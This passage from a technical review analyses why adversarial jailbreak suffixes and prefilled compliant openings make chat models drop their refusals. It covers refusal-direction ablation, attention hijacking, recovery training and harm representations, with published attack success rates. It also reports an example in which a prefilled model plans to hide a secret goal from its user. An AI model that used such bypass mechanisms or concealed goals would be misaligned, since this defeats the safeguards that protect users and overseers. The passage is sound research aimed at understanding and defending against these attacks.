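sentences. In words, if training has made bad behaviour rare without removing it, some prompt will bring it back, and the prompt can be short because its length depends only on the logarithm of the rarity.

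The proof relies on how a prompt $s$ changes the weights. By Bayes' rule, the ill-behaved component's weight becomes

$$w_{-}(s) = \left(1 + \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} \cdot \frac{\mathbb{P}_{+}(s)}{\mathbb{P}_{-}(s)}\right)^{-1}$$

so a prompt that is much more probable under $\mathbb{P}_{-}$ than under $\mathbb{P}_{+}$ brings this weight close to 1. To show that such a prompt exists, Wolf and colleagues build one by sampling sentences from $\mathbb{P}_{-}$ itself. On average each sentence adds more than $\beta$ to the logarithm of the ratio, so at least one series of $n$ sentences favours the ill-behaved component by a factor above $e^{\beta n}$. This soon outweighs even a tiny $\alpha$.

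For Llama models and behaviours such as disagreeableness, they estimate $\log(1/\alpha)$ at 18 to 30 and $\beta$ at 5 to 20. The ill-behaved component's starting weight would then be between one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. Yet with $\epsilon = 0.1$ the formula gives a prompt length of only about one to seven sentences. Nobody can extract the real components from a model, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama-2-13B-Chat to behave badly and used it as a stand-in for the ill-behaved component. About three sentences sampled from the copy were enough to make the original model behave badly too.

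They also found that $\beta$ was about five times larger in the chat model than in its base model, which they take as a hint that training on human preferences makes bad behaviour rarer but easier for a prompt to pick out. That conjecture doesn't fit suffixes well, because Meade and colleagues found preference-trained models the hardest to attack.

### Meaningless strings and the theorem

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a meaningless suffix will work, but part of its proof still applies. The formula for $w_{-}(s)$ holds for any string with nonzero probability, and only the ratio of the string's probabilities under the two components matters. A jumble with a probability of $10^{-80}$ under the ill-behaved component and $10^{-90}$ under the well-behaved one would be very unlikely under both, but would still favour the ill-behaved one by ten billion to one. The high perplexity of suffixes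 is therefore not an argument against character shift.

But the theorem proves that a suitable prompt exists by sampling from $\mathbb{P}_{-}$, so it covers only prompts that an ill-behaved speaker would produce, such as a run of disagreeable remarks. It gives no reason to expect a string of brackets and scraps of code to work. The many-shot jailbreak, which is full of examples of an Assistant complying with harmful requests, is much closer to the prompts the theorem describes.

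The search for a suffix also has a different objective, the probability of the compliant opening, which in the two-component model is

$$w_{-}(s)\,\mathbb{P}_{-}(\text{opening} \mid s) + \bigl(1 - w_{-}(s)\bigr)\,\mathbb{P}_{+}(\text{opening} \mid s)$$

The search can raise this by increasing $w_{-}$, or by finding a string after which even the well-behaved component begins with "Sure". Wolf and colleagues assume that $\mathbb{P}_{-}$ behaves badly after every prompt, but they allow $\mathbb{P}_{+}$ to behave badly after some. Degraded simulation is therefore possible in their framework, but the theorem doesn't determine how often it happens.

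In these terms, Marks and colleagues doubt that the string is much more probable alongside a compliant Assistant than alongside a refusing one. The reader who commented on their post suspects that the model does give it a much higher probability alongside the compliant one. In the invented example, raising the compliant Assistant's weight from 0.01 to 0.96 requires a string that is about 2,400 times as probable under that character as under the alternatives. Over 20 tokens, that is an average factor of only about 1.5 per token, so no single token would have to mean anything like "comply".

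The origin of such a preference is harder to explain. Zou and colleagues found their strings by searching on already trained models, so those models can't have seen the strings next to compliant replies during training. The preference would have to come from how a network extrapolates to text unlike anything in its training data.

This kind of likelihood ratio has been tested in practice once. In *Blink of an eye*, Li, Karan and Chen (2025) treat a model's output as a mixture of safe and harmful replies, and a jailbreak as the output settling into the harmful part. They used likelihood ratios to detect five types of jailbreak, and caught jailbreaks at 5 to 10 times the rate at which they wrongly flagged harmless prompts. If such a detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts, it would catch only 5% to 10% of jailbreaks.

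Their components are also kinds of reply rather than characters. A harmful reply belongs to the harmful component whether it was produced by a reckless Assistant, another speaker or a badly written Assistant. Their theory is therefore compatible with all four explanations.

### What each explanation predicts

Compliance rates don't distinguish between the explanations, so tests have to measure other features of the attacked model. The table lists what the simplest version of each explanation predicts.

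| | Voice of the response | Competence | Harmless questions with the suffix present | Internal measures of persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Another speaker, or text with no speaker | That of whatever replaces the Assistant | The Assistant is missing here too | Far from the default Assistant |
| Degraded simulation | The Assistant's, with lapses and contradictions | Lower, unless the fault affects only refusal | Worse answers | Close to normal, although the words don't fit them |
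| Character shift | The Assistant's, but more eager or reckless | Intact | Competent answers with the same new disposition, such as more flattery | Still an Assistant, but with changed traits |
| Refusal bypass | The Assistant's usual voice | Intact | Normal answers | Unchanged, while signs of refusal weaken |

Degraded simulation predicts a general loss of competence only if the fault is broad. The analogy with an intoxicated author suggests a broad fault, because a drunk author would presumably write everything worse. A "bug" could affect only refusals, which would leave competence intact and make the explanation very hard to distinguish from refusal bypass. The analogy is therefore easier to test than the claim that there is a "bug".

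For harmless questions, the suffix should be compared with a random string of the same length, since any gibberish might distract a model a little. Under refusal bypass, the one change should be that the model answers innocent requests it sometimes refuses because they sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer.

The internal measures differ in what they can detect. The direction in *The Assistant Axis* tracks distance from the default Assistant, so it should show when a model has stopped playing the Assistant, but it might not distinguish an Assistant that refuses from one that complies. Anthropic found that steering models towards the Assistant end made them more resistant to 1,100 jailbreak attempts, but those attempts worked by giving the model another persona to adopt, which a suffix doesn't visibly do. Testing for a change of character would require measuring particular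 traits. Chen and others (2025), cited by Marks and colleagues, found directions for several traits, including sycophancy, which is close to the "base desire to please" in the reader's suggestion.

### Whether the explanations exclude one another

The network computes both the weights and the words, so a bug could affect either. A bug that affects the weights, as in the reader's idea about overlapping directions, can cause a character shift. A bug rules out a character shift only if it occurs after the network has computed the weights. Marks and colleagues seem to place it there, since they describe bugs that corrupt the model's "rendition" of the Assistant. Both sides could agree that something in the network has gone wrong and still disagree about whether the model ends up representing a compliant character.

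The boundary between refusal bypass and character shift depends partly on whether refusing harmful requests counts as one of the Assistant's traits. If it does, removing it changes the character by definition. The distinction is useful only if refusal can change while the rest of the character stays the same. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports that assigning a persona to the target model strongly affected how susceptible it was to jailbreaks, which gives some reason to doubt that refusal and character can be cleanly separated. But searches run with and without the persona produced exactly the same suffix for 79.6% of requests. The persona apparently influenced whether a suffix worked more than which suffix the search found, though identical suffixes could also mean that the search barely moved from its starting point.

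Mechanistic findings can also fit more than one explanation. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) reports that successful suffixes dominate the computation just before the reply begins and suppress the contribution of the user's request. If the network barely represents the request as harmful, the gate may never fire, which is refusal bypass. Or the model may be writing what a well-meaning Assistant would say to a request it had only partly read. That counts as degraded simulation under the definition used here, because the Assistant would reply differently to the actual request. The character's values would still be intact.

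Different explanations can apply at different moments in the same reply. Suppose that in the invented example a fault makes the refusing Assistant begin with a compliant opening, and that the model then treats those words as evidence about the character in the usual way. The refusing Assistant's weight would fall from 0.98 to about 0.34 ($0.0098 / 0.0288$), while the compliant Assistant and the catch-all would each rise from 0.01 to about 0.33 ($0.0095 / 0.0288$). The reply would begin as degraded simulation and, a few words later, become partly a character shift and partly stopping. A measurement of persona taken late in a reply may therefore show the effect of the opening and miss that of the suffix.

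## Why a compliant opening carries the rest of the response

A suffix attack has to succeed twice. The suffix must get the model to open its reply compliantly, and the reply must then go on as it began. For a request $x$ with a suffix $s$, the probability of a reply made up of an opening $o$ and a remainder $z$ is

$$p(o, z \mid x, s) = p(o \mid x, s)\; p(z \mid x, s, o)$$

The search's loss measures only $p(o \mid x, s)$, the probability of the opening. Prefilling supplies the opening without a suffix, so the rest of the response can be studied separately.

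### The inference from the opening

Marks and colleagues hold that the model takes a compliant opening as evidence that the Assistant is complying, and some invented numbers show how strong this inference could be. Suppose that before the reply begins, the model gives a probability of 0.02 to the Assistant complying with a harmful request. Suppose also that the compliant opening has a probability of 0.6 if the Assistant is complying and 0.001 if it is refusing. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is complying, given the opening, is

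$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.6}{0.02 \times 0.6 + 0.98 \times 0.001} = \frac{0.012}{0.01298} \approx 0.92$$

A few opening words have taken the model from almost certain to refuse to almost certain to comply, because an Assistant that complies is 600 times as likely to use them as one that refuses.

But the figure of 0.001 describes a refusing Assistant in an ordinary conversation. If a suffix corrupts the simulation so that even a refusing Assistant opens this way 30% of the time, the opening is poor evidence, and the same calculation gives only about 0.04. Marks and colleagues' account of suffixes therefore needs an assumption they don't state: the bug changes which words the model writes without changing what the model infers from them. This can happen in a neural network, which needn't be consistent from one token to the next, but then the inference doesn't follow from Bayes' rule alone.

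### Safety training and the first few words

Another explanation of why openings matter makes no mention of characters. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that training a model to refuse mostly changes how it starts a reply. They took 330 harmful requests, had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 write harmful answers to them, and fed each answer token by token to a safety-trained model and to its base model. At each position $k$ they compared the two models' predictions for the next token by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

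$$D_k = \sum_{v} p_{\text{trained}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \log \frac{p_{\text{trained}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here $v$ runs over the vocabulary and $y_{<k}$ is the harmful answer before token $k$. The divergence is 0 when the two models' predictions are identical. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later. After those first tokens, the safety-trained model predicted the rest of the harmful answer much as the base model did.

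Even base models usually answer safely when their reply starts with a refusal. Base Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but only to 2.1% when Qi and colleagues began its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B, the same opening cut the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pre-training had taught these models how a refusal continues, so safety training could succeed by teaching them to start one. Llama-2-7B-Chat, the safety-trained version, began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases.

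Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn more than how to open with a refusal. People who write example replies don't naturally start explaining how to commit a burglary and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, developers score the model's own replies, and a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening for them to penalise.

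Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a reason based on the size of training updates. When a model trains on a token to which it already gives probability $p$, the update to that token's score is proportional to $1 - p$. If a refusal's first word has a probability of 0.1 and a later word has 0.95, the first word's update is 18 times as large. The base model can already finish a refusal once it has begun, so training mostly teaches it to start one. Their proof assumes that later tokens are almost certain. In the base models they measured, the probabilities rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5, so the assumption holds only loosely.

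### Training models to recover

If this is right, teaching a model to abandon a harmful opening should protect it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests. Half of the training replies to these were normal refusals, and the rest began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before switching to a refusal. They also trained the model on ordinary requests, and it stayed almost as useful as before. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

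| Attack | Before recovery training | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 prefilled tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| 40 prefilled tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Suffix, on the same set of requests | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Suffix, on the requests of Zou and colleagues | 65.6 | 19.0 |

The training nearly stopped prefilling attacks from working, but suffixes still succeeded on almost a fifth of requests. If suffixes worked only by producing a compliant opening, the two attacks should have failed together. Perhaps the suffixes that still worked produced openings that were longer or committed the model more firmly than those covered in training, or perhaps a suffix keeps influencing the reply after the opening, which is consistent with the equation, where $s$ appears in both factors.

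Later results make the gap look less fundamental. Lyu and colleagues trained the same model to return to refusing after a harmful phrase at any point in its reply, and the success rate of suffix attacks fell from 34.5% to 2.5% on 200 requests. They didn't run suffix attacks on a model trained to recover only at the start, so the improvement may not come from the variety of positions. That variety did help when a 25-token harmful phrase was placed in the middle of a refusal. The model continued the phrase 2.7% of the time after training at all positions, compared with 18.4% after training only at the start.

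Recovery training also works less well against long prefills. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) prefilled 500 tokens of harmful text in the response of a Gemma-2-9B model trained much as Qi and colleagues had trained theirs. It refused to continue between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests, while the ordinary version almost never refused. Larger and newer models have this weakness too. Claude Sonnet 4, which Zhang and colleagues describe as strongly trained to recover, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 prefilled tokens.

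Other training methods affect later parts of the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) treats shallow safety as incomplete learning at later token positions, and reports that targeted training cut harmful responses from 96.1% to 16.4%.

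For models that write out their reasoning before answering, researchers have applied recovery training to the reasoning itself. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) describes starting a model's reasoning with unsafe thoughts taken from another model and rewarding the model for reaching a safe answer. The benefit carried over to ordinary requests. *Self-ReSET* (2026) objects that fixed prefilled passages may not resemble the mistakes a model makes by itself, and trains models to recover from their own unsafe reasoning. The objection also applies to suffix attacks, where the model writes the bad opening itself.

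The part of the output that safety training changes most also depends on what developers have the model write first. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses the conversation and records a decision before it responds. Training changed the model's predictions mostly during the assessment and around the decision, and much less afterwards, so refusal is apparently not tied to the opening words themselves.

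Recovery training is compatible with the idea that the model makes an inference about the Assistant. On that view, the training teaches the model that a refusing Assistant sometimes starts to comply and then stops. In the invented example, raising the probability that a refusing Assistant produces the compliant opening from 0.001 to 0.1 lowers the probability of compliance after that opening from 0.92 to 0.11. But the training would also work on a model that merely continued text, by giving it examples in which a refusal follows a compliant opening.

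### Cutting the model off from its opening

Kwon's July 2026 preprint, *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, examined prefilling inside four small open models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. On the smallest, Qwen2.5-1.5B, starting the reply with "Sure, here is" reduced refusal of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. Kwon then asked whether the model keeps complying because it keeps attending to those words.

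To test this, Kwon blocked roughly the first nine generated tokens from attending to the prefilled opening, in every layer, on 100 requests. Blocking any attention might disturb a model, so a control removed the same total amount of attention from other parts of the prompt. The table gives percentages of replies. "Harmful content" is a strict automatic count of replies with procedural detail, so the two columns needn't add up to 100.

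| Attention blocked | Refusal | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 51 |
| To the opening, early in the reply | 24 | 18 |
| Same amount, to other parts of the prompt, early | 1 | 50 |
| To the opening, late in the reply | 4 | 53 |
| To the opening, throughout | 29 | 3 |

Refusal returned only when Kwon blocked attention to the opening itself, and only if the block came early. Phi-3-mini, from a different developer, behaved almost identically, with 25% refusal against 1% for the control. One reason refusal returned only partially may be that the block can't affect the first generated token. The model computes that token at the last word of the opening, so the reply has already started towards compliance.

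Blocking attention throughout reduced harmful content much more than it increased refusals. Only 3% of replies contained procedural detail, but only 29% were refusals. If the opening had been the only evidence for a complying Assistant, hiding it should have brought back the refusing Assistant in most replies. Instead, many neither refused nor gave usable instructions. This counts somewhat against the inference account, although removing part of a model's attention puts it in a condition that did not occur in training.

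Kwon also ran the experiment on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has had no safety training and so has no trained refusal to restore. Harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, and stayed at 64% in the control. A 7-billion-parameter base model showed a similar drop. Kwon concludes that the opening works mostly because the model conditions on what it has already written, as language models do with any text, and not because it actively suppresses its refusal. Safety training did have a small effect. When the block reduced the probability of the compliant continuation, the safety-trained model shifted about eight times as much probability to refusal words as the base model did.

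The evidence has limits besides the size of the models. On the 7-billion-parameter safety-trained model, the effect on harmful content replicated, but the return of refusal did not clearly replicate. Kwon did not test whether suffixes work in the same way.

### A character or a continuation

The result from the base model doesn't decide between plain continuation and an inference about the Assistant, though it seems to favour plain continuation. Kwon contrasts generic conditioning with a mechanism specific to safety training, but the inference that Marks and colleagues describe is also generic. They hold that a base model already simulates a rudimentary Assistant when it reads a dialogue, and it could draw conclusions about that Assistant, or any other speaker, from their first words.

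The two accounts differ only if the model infers something about the Assistant that goes beyond the present reply. From a compliant opening, the model could infer that the Assistant is answering this request, or that it is the sort of character that answers such requests. The first inference is hard to distinguish from continuing the text consistently. The second should last and affect what the Assistant does next.

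Zhang and colleagues interrupted harmful replies and inserted the label that opens an Assistant turn, and the models tended to refuse from there on. For Claude Sonnet 4, this restored refusal to over 95%, even after 500 prefilled tokens. If the model had concluded that this Assistant was a compliant character, hundreds of tokens of harmful text should have made further compliance likely, as the examples in a many-shot jailbreak do. A defender of the inference account could reply that the label is itself strong evidence for the default Assistant, because so much safety training happened immediately after it. Even so, inserting the label was enough to override whatever the model had inferred from the opening.

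Lyu and colleagues' experiment, which inserted harmful phrases into the middle of refusals, supports the same conclusion. Before recovery training, the model continued from the harmful phrase more than 75% of the time, even though a clear refusal came before it. The refusal should be good evidence about the speaker's character, but a few recent words outweighed it. This would be expected if the model mostly follows the latest change of direction in the text, although a self-contradictory reply may not support any sensible conclusion about the speaker.

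Some findings suggest that the Assistant's character matters. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave models harmless choices, such as indie games or blockbuster games, and inserted text arguing for one side. They kept the choices harmless so that they wouldn't mistake an ordinary refusal for a reaction to the inserted text. All eight models were more likely to depart from the inserted position when it went against their usual preference. When Claude Opus 4.5's inserted reasoning argued against its preference, it returned to its own choice 48.6% of the time. A system that only extended the latest text would not do this so selectively. The model accepted the inserted text more often when it was the first 25 or so words of the visible answer, which is closer to a compliant opening. In 28% of cases, it followed the inserted words but identified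 them as not its own when asked.

Kwon reports a similar sensitivity with a weaker opening. After the words "I understand you're asking", which don't commit the Assistant to either complying or refusing, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 41 harmful requests and complied with 29. The strength of the model's internal representation of harm predicted the outcome moderately well. After "Sure, here is", the model complied with nearly every request, so there was little variation left to predict. Bayesian updating would produce this pattern, since prior beliefs matter most when the evidence is weak, but so would a simpler competition between a tendency to refuse and a tendency to continue.

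In an example from Marks and colleagues, an opening does seem to imply a personality. They began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a thought about not revealing a secret goal. The model made the goal paperclip production, a familiar motive of dangerous AIs in fiction, and planned how to hide it while giving the user a friendly answer. But text about secretive AIs often mentions paperclips, so a model that was only continuing such text, without taking on a character, would do much the same.

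Overall, the experiments on harmful replies fit a local tendency to continue the text better than a lasting judgement about who the Assistant is. They don't rule out the weaker claim that Marks and colleagues make about the opening, that the model infers the Assistant is complying on this occasion, because that inference predicts nearly the same words as plain continuation.

### What prefilling leaves unexplained

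Prefilling may also be an imperfect guide to what happens after a suffix. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found that post-trained models are more certain about the next token when continuing their own text than when continuing another model's. They attribute part of the effect to unexpected input, which makes the model's next predictions less certain. A prefilled "Sure" after a harmful request is unexpected, but a suffix is optimised to make that word likely. The opening might therefore do more to keep the model complying in a suffix attack than in a prefilling attack. The difference in certainty was almost absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest at 70 billion, so it would be hard to detect in small models like Kwon's.

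The four explanations differ on why the suffix makes a compliant opening likely. Each is compatible with the same account of how that opening leads to the rest of the response, so even a complete account would not settle what the suffix does to the Assistant.

Prefilling can't show why a model would write a compliant opening itself, since the opening is inserted by hand. The prefilled words come after the harmful request, so the model's computation over the request is the same with or without them. In Kwon's experiments, the representation of harm was as strong for requests the model went on to answer as for those it refused. A suffix is part of the prompt, so it can alter the model's state before the reply begins.

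## What the suffix does to refusal inside the model

About a year after the first adversarial suffixes appeared, researchers learned to turn refusal off and on in open chat models by editing their activations. If a suffix alters the activations in the same way, it could get the model to comply without changing the Assistant's character, which is the refusal bypass explanation.

### Finding and testing a refusal direction

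Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded its activations at the closing tokens of the chat format, which mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the Assistant's. They averaged the activations over each set and subtracted one average from the other:

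$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} a(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} a(x)$$

Here $H$ is the set of harmful requests, $B$ the set of harmless ones, and $a(x)$ the activations for request $x$ at one layer and one token. Averaging cancels most of what is specific to individual requests, so $r$ points from a typical harmless request towards a typical harmful one. Each combination of layer and closing token gives a candidate for $r$, and Arditi and colleagues kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests while changing the model's other behaviour least.

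A difference between two averages might only accompany refusal, so they tested whether it also causes refusal. They added $r$ to the activations for harmless requests, and for harmful requests they removed the direction:

$$a' = a - (\hat{r} \cdot a)\,\hat{r}$$

where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. The product $\hat{r} \cdot a$ measures how much of the direction the activations contain, so the subtraction leaves none of it. They did this at every layer and every token.

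Removing the direction made the models comply with harmful requests. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share of replies containing a standard refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that a safety classifier judged safe fell from 97% to 15%. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma-7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous, and refused to list some verbs on the grounds that doing so would be "illegal and unethical".

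Later work still uses the method, with variations. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) contrasts requests the model refused with requests it didn't, instead of harmful requests with harmless ones. The two contrasts usually select similar requests, but in the network one could pick out the decision to refuse a request and the other the harm in it.

### One direction or several

Newer papers dispute that a single direction is enough. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises a 2025 paper by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found cones in activation space within which any direction can control refusal. They also argue that researchers must account for nonlinear effects to tell which of these directions belong to separate mechanisms.

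*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and finds that they differ. Refusals based on safety or content policy resemble one another more than they resemble refusals of tasks that are underspecified or that the model can't do. But steering along any of the directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused, and removing a direction left other components of refusal in place. The paper's explanation is that all refusals share a core of features, and each kind also has its own features that shape how the model phrases the refusal.

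For refusal bypass, the core that all safety refusals share matters more than the number of directions. A suffix doesn't have to target one exact direction if it weakens that core.

### The direction when a suffix is present

Arditi and colleagues tested one suffix on Qwen-1.8B-Chat, the smallest of their models. They took 128 harmful requests that the model refused and ran each one unmodified, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. They measured the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activations at the last token before the reply. This measure is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The similarity was high for the unmodified requests and stayed high with the random strings, but the adversarial suffix lowered it to about the level of harmless requests.

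They also looked for the parts of the network responsible for the drop. Attention works through many units, called heads, each of which gives its own weights to the earlier tokens. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally attended to the harmful request. With the suffix present, they attended mostly to the suffix, and their contribution to the refusal direction fell sharply. Random strings diverted their attention less.

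This is good evidence that the suffix suppresses the refusal direction, at least in one small model. It doesn't rule out other effects, and a comparison that Arditi and colleagues made for another purpose suggests that suffixes sometimes have them. On 159 harmful requests, they compared removing the direction with using a suffix optimised separately for each request. The table gives the percentage of requests for which each attack succeeded.

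| Model | Direction removed, no system prompt | Direction removed, default system prompt | Suffix, default system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 79.9 | 22.6 | 34.5 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 61.0 | 6.9 | 28.0 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 62.9 | 4.4 | 36.0 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 74.8 | 79.2 | 79.5 |
| Qwen-14B-Chat | 74.8 | 84.3 | 83.5 |

On the Qwen models, the suffixes did about as well as removing the refusal direction, as one would expect if they worked by suppressing it. They did better than removal on the Llama-2 models with their default system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines. A suffix that only suppressed this direction shouldn't beat removing it, unless the removal spoiled some of the answers, so the suffixes probably also affect something else in Llama-2. This other effect may be specific to each request, because a suffix optimised for many requests did roughly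 as well as removal, with success rates of 20.0%, 8.7% and 5.5% on the three Llama-2 models.

### How the suffix dominates the last tokens

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, by Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, examines far more suffixes. They produced 1,200 for Gemma-2-2B, each optimised on one request, and tried them on 741 harmful requests. They define a suffix's universality as the percentage of requests on which it works. Most suffixes had a universality above 2%, and the strongest had 20% to 60%.

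They first tested how the suffix's influence reaches the reply. Information can pass from one token to another only through attention, so they blocked attention to the suffix from different parts of the text that followed it. Nearly every attack failed when the closing tokens of the chat format couldn't attend to the suffix, but attacks failed only occasionally when the reply couldn't attend to it.

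When the test was repeated with the compliant opening already written in, the block still made more than 60% of the attacks fail for most suffixes. The suffix therefore does more than produce that opening. This could be why the recovery training of Qi and colleagues worked less well against suffixes than against prefilling.

The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse, copying what attention added at the closing tokens during a successful attack into a failed attack on the same request. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. Much of the suffix's effect is therefore in place before the model starts writing.

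To measure how strongly the suffix dominates at this point, they split up what attention adds to the activations at the last closing token. If $Y$ is the total that attention adds there in one layer, and $Y_T$ the part that comes from a group of tokens $T$, such as the suffix or the request, then the dominance of that group is

$$D_T = \frac{\langle Y_T, Y \rangle}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}$$

The numerator is the dot product of the two, which measures how much they point in the same direction. The values for all the tokens add up to 1, so $D_T$ is roughly $T$'s share of the total. When a suffix succeeded, its share was unusually high in the upper layers, and the request's share almost disappeared.

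Ben-Tov and colleagues tried replacing the suffix with random words, irrelevant facts, style instructions, and forceful commands to begin with "Sure". Optimised suffixes had about 1.5 times the dominance of any of these. If a suffix were a garbled version of the command, we might expect it to be about as dominant as the command. This counts a little against the suggestion, made by the reader who commented on Marks and colleagues' post, that the model treats the string as an instruction.

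More dominant suffixes also tended to be more universal. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation was 0.55 at the most informative layer of Gemma-2-2B (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). On Qwen2.5-1.5B it was 0.62. The relationship held even among attacks that the model refused, so dominance isn't just a by-product of compliance. But correlations of this size leave much of the variation in universality unexplained.

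Finally, they weakened the effect while the model was running. They found the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's text to the closing tokens and cut them to a tenth of their strength, without using the suffix's location. On a test set built so that 60% of the attacks succeeded, the success rate fell to 9% on Gemma-2-2B, 16% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 24% on Llama-3.1-8B. The largest drop in score on two ordinary benchmarks was just over 2 percentage points.

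The experiment doesn't establish that the Assistant was ready to refuse all along and that the suffix only blocked the refusal. If the suffix made the model represent a more compliant Assistant, that effect would also have to travel through attention, and cutting the links would undo it too. Dominance measures how much the suffix adds to the activations at the last tokens, not what it adds. Ben-Tov and colleagues leave open which directions the suffix strengthens.

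### Whether the model still represents the request as harmful

The attention heads that feed the refusal direction attend less to the request when a suffix is present. Even so, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that the model often still registers that the request is harmful.

The study compared activations in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last closing token. It started from the observation that the closing tokens matter for refusal. Without them, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 58.9% of harmful requests, compared with 96% in the normal format.

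Harm and refusal usually go together, so Zhao and colleagues looked at cases where they come apart. Some harmful requests get an answer, and models sometimes refuse harmless ones. Llama-3, for instance, refused to advise a user on the easiest way to "sever my employment with a company". At each place, the researchers computed the average activations for ordinary harmful requests and for ordinary harmless ones, and scored a new request by which average it resembled more:

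$$\Delta = \cos(a, \mu_{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(a, \mu_{\text{harmless}})$$

The score is an average over all layers. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests mostly scored as harmful even if the model went on to answer them, and harmless ones mostly scored as harmless even if the model refused. At the last closing token, the score instead followed the model's response, so requests it refused mostly scored as harmful and those it answered mostly scored as harmless.

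To show that the harmfulness and refusal directions are distinct, they used a task in which recognising harm and refusing call for opposite answers. After each request, they added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model should answer with "Certainly" or "No". On harmless requests, pushing the model's activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", so the model now treated the request as harmful. Pushing them along the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No". The refusal direction seems to produce refusing words without changing the model's judgement of the request. On this account, Gemma-7B's claim that yoga is dangerous was a reason supplied to fit the refusal.

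Zhao and colleagues found that when adversarial suffixes successfully jailbroke the model, the refusal score generally fell below zero, but the harmfulness score often stayed high. The table compares how often the harmfulness score still indicated a harmful request with adversarial suffixes and with requests reworded to persuade the model.

| Model | Adversarial suffix | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
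| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100.0 | 41.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 91.0 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 100.0 | 75.0 |

Persuasion could apparently make a harmful request look harmless to the model, but suffixes rarely did. Arditi and colleagues report that another 2023 paper by Andy Zou and different colleagues, on reading and steering model representations, had also found that suffixes barely changed the model's representation of harm.

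Llama-2's 100% for suffixes is weaker evidence than it seems, because the score for that model tends to classify messages as harmful. On a separate set of real user messages, it classified only 35.3% of the safe ones correctly, while the scores for the other two models classified at least 80% correctly. A harmless request with the same suffix would be a useful control, because strange text might itself raise the score.

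The researchers also leave unclear where they read the score. They define the place as the last token of the user's instruction, which could be the end of the request or the end of the suffix. The network computes its activations at each token from that token and the ones before it, so a suffix can't alter the activations at the request's tokens. A score read at the end of the request would therefore be the same with or without the suffix, and only a score read at the end of the suffix would show that the recognition of harm survived an input that might have erased it.

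The suffix can stop later tokens from using the information that the request is harmful, but it can't delete that information. This fits the finding that, during an attack, the request contributes almost nothing at the closing tokens, where the reply begins. The reply still addresses the request, so the model must draw on the request again as it writes. Incomplete processing of the request could explain a compliant opening, but a detailed and relevant answer is harder to explain that way.

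Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) found in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* that jailbreaks move activations away from directions associated with harmfulness, which suggests that the model no longer represents the request as harmful. They measured this at the last token before the reply. If Zhao and colleagues are right that this token mainly reflects whether the model will refuse, then jailbroken requests resemble harmless ones there simply because the model is about to answer both. The two groups' measurements are consistent, but they interpret them differently.

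### The argument for refusal bypass

One can argue from these findings that the suffix makes the model comply by suppressing refusal, and leaves the rest of the Assistant's character unchanged. A model can recognise a harmful request without refusing it, so refusing is a separate step.

There is decent evidence that models represent harm separately from refusal. Besides running the steering experiments, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to comply with new harmful requests, but their harmfulness scores hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the two can be separated, but allow that models may encode them in other ways and that larger models may differ.

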